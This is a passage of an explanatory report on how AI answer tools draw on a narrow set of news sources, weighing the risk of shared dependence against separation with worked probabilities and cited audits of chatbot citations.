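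Giving everyone the same answer is a separate danger, as the example of the ten articles about the water shows. If the tool picks five articles afresh for each resident, 78 per cent of residents get an answer based on at least one dissenting article, and they can tell the others about it. If it picks five once and gives everyone the same answer, the chance that it leaves out both dissenting articles is still 22 per cent, but in that case no resident gets an answer based on either of them.

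So far, the evidence supports the risk of shared dependence more strongly than that of separation. The audits repeatedly find that citations are concentrated on a few sources, and The Washington Post's readers had more topics in common with each other when they had AI answers. The evidence for separation comes mostly from short experiments and invented questions, and Huang and colleagues did not measure personalisation, despite their paper's title.

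AI answers depend mainly on whichever outlets the tool favours. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced the sources five models used for the 2026 Senate races and found that Grok relied on the New York Times and Claude on Wikipedia. Answers may be getting more varied. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Give You a Smaller Slice of Knowledge Than Google* (2026) reports an analysis of 27 systems in which chatbots' answers contained a wider range of claims than three years earlier, though even the most varied system gave a range nearly 19 per cent narrower than a web search.

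This matters more to a town the more its residents rely on such tools. In IPPR's *AI's got news for you*, 24 per cent of people said they used AI every week to look for information.
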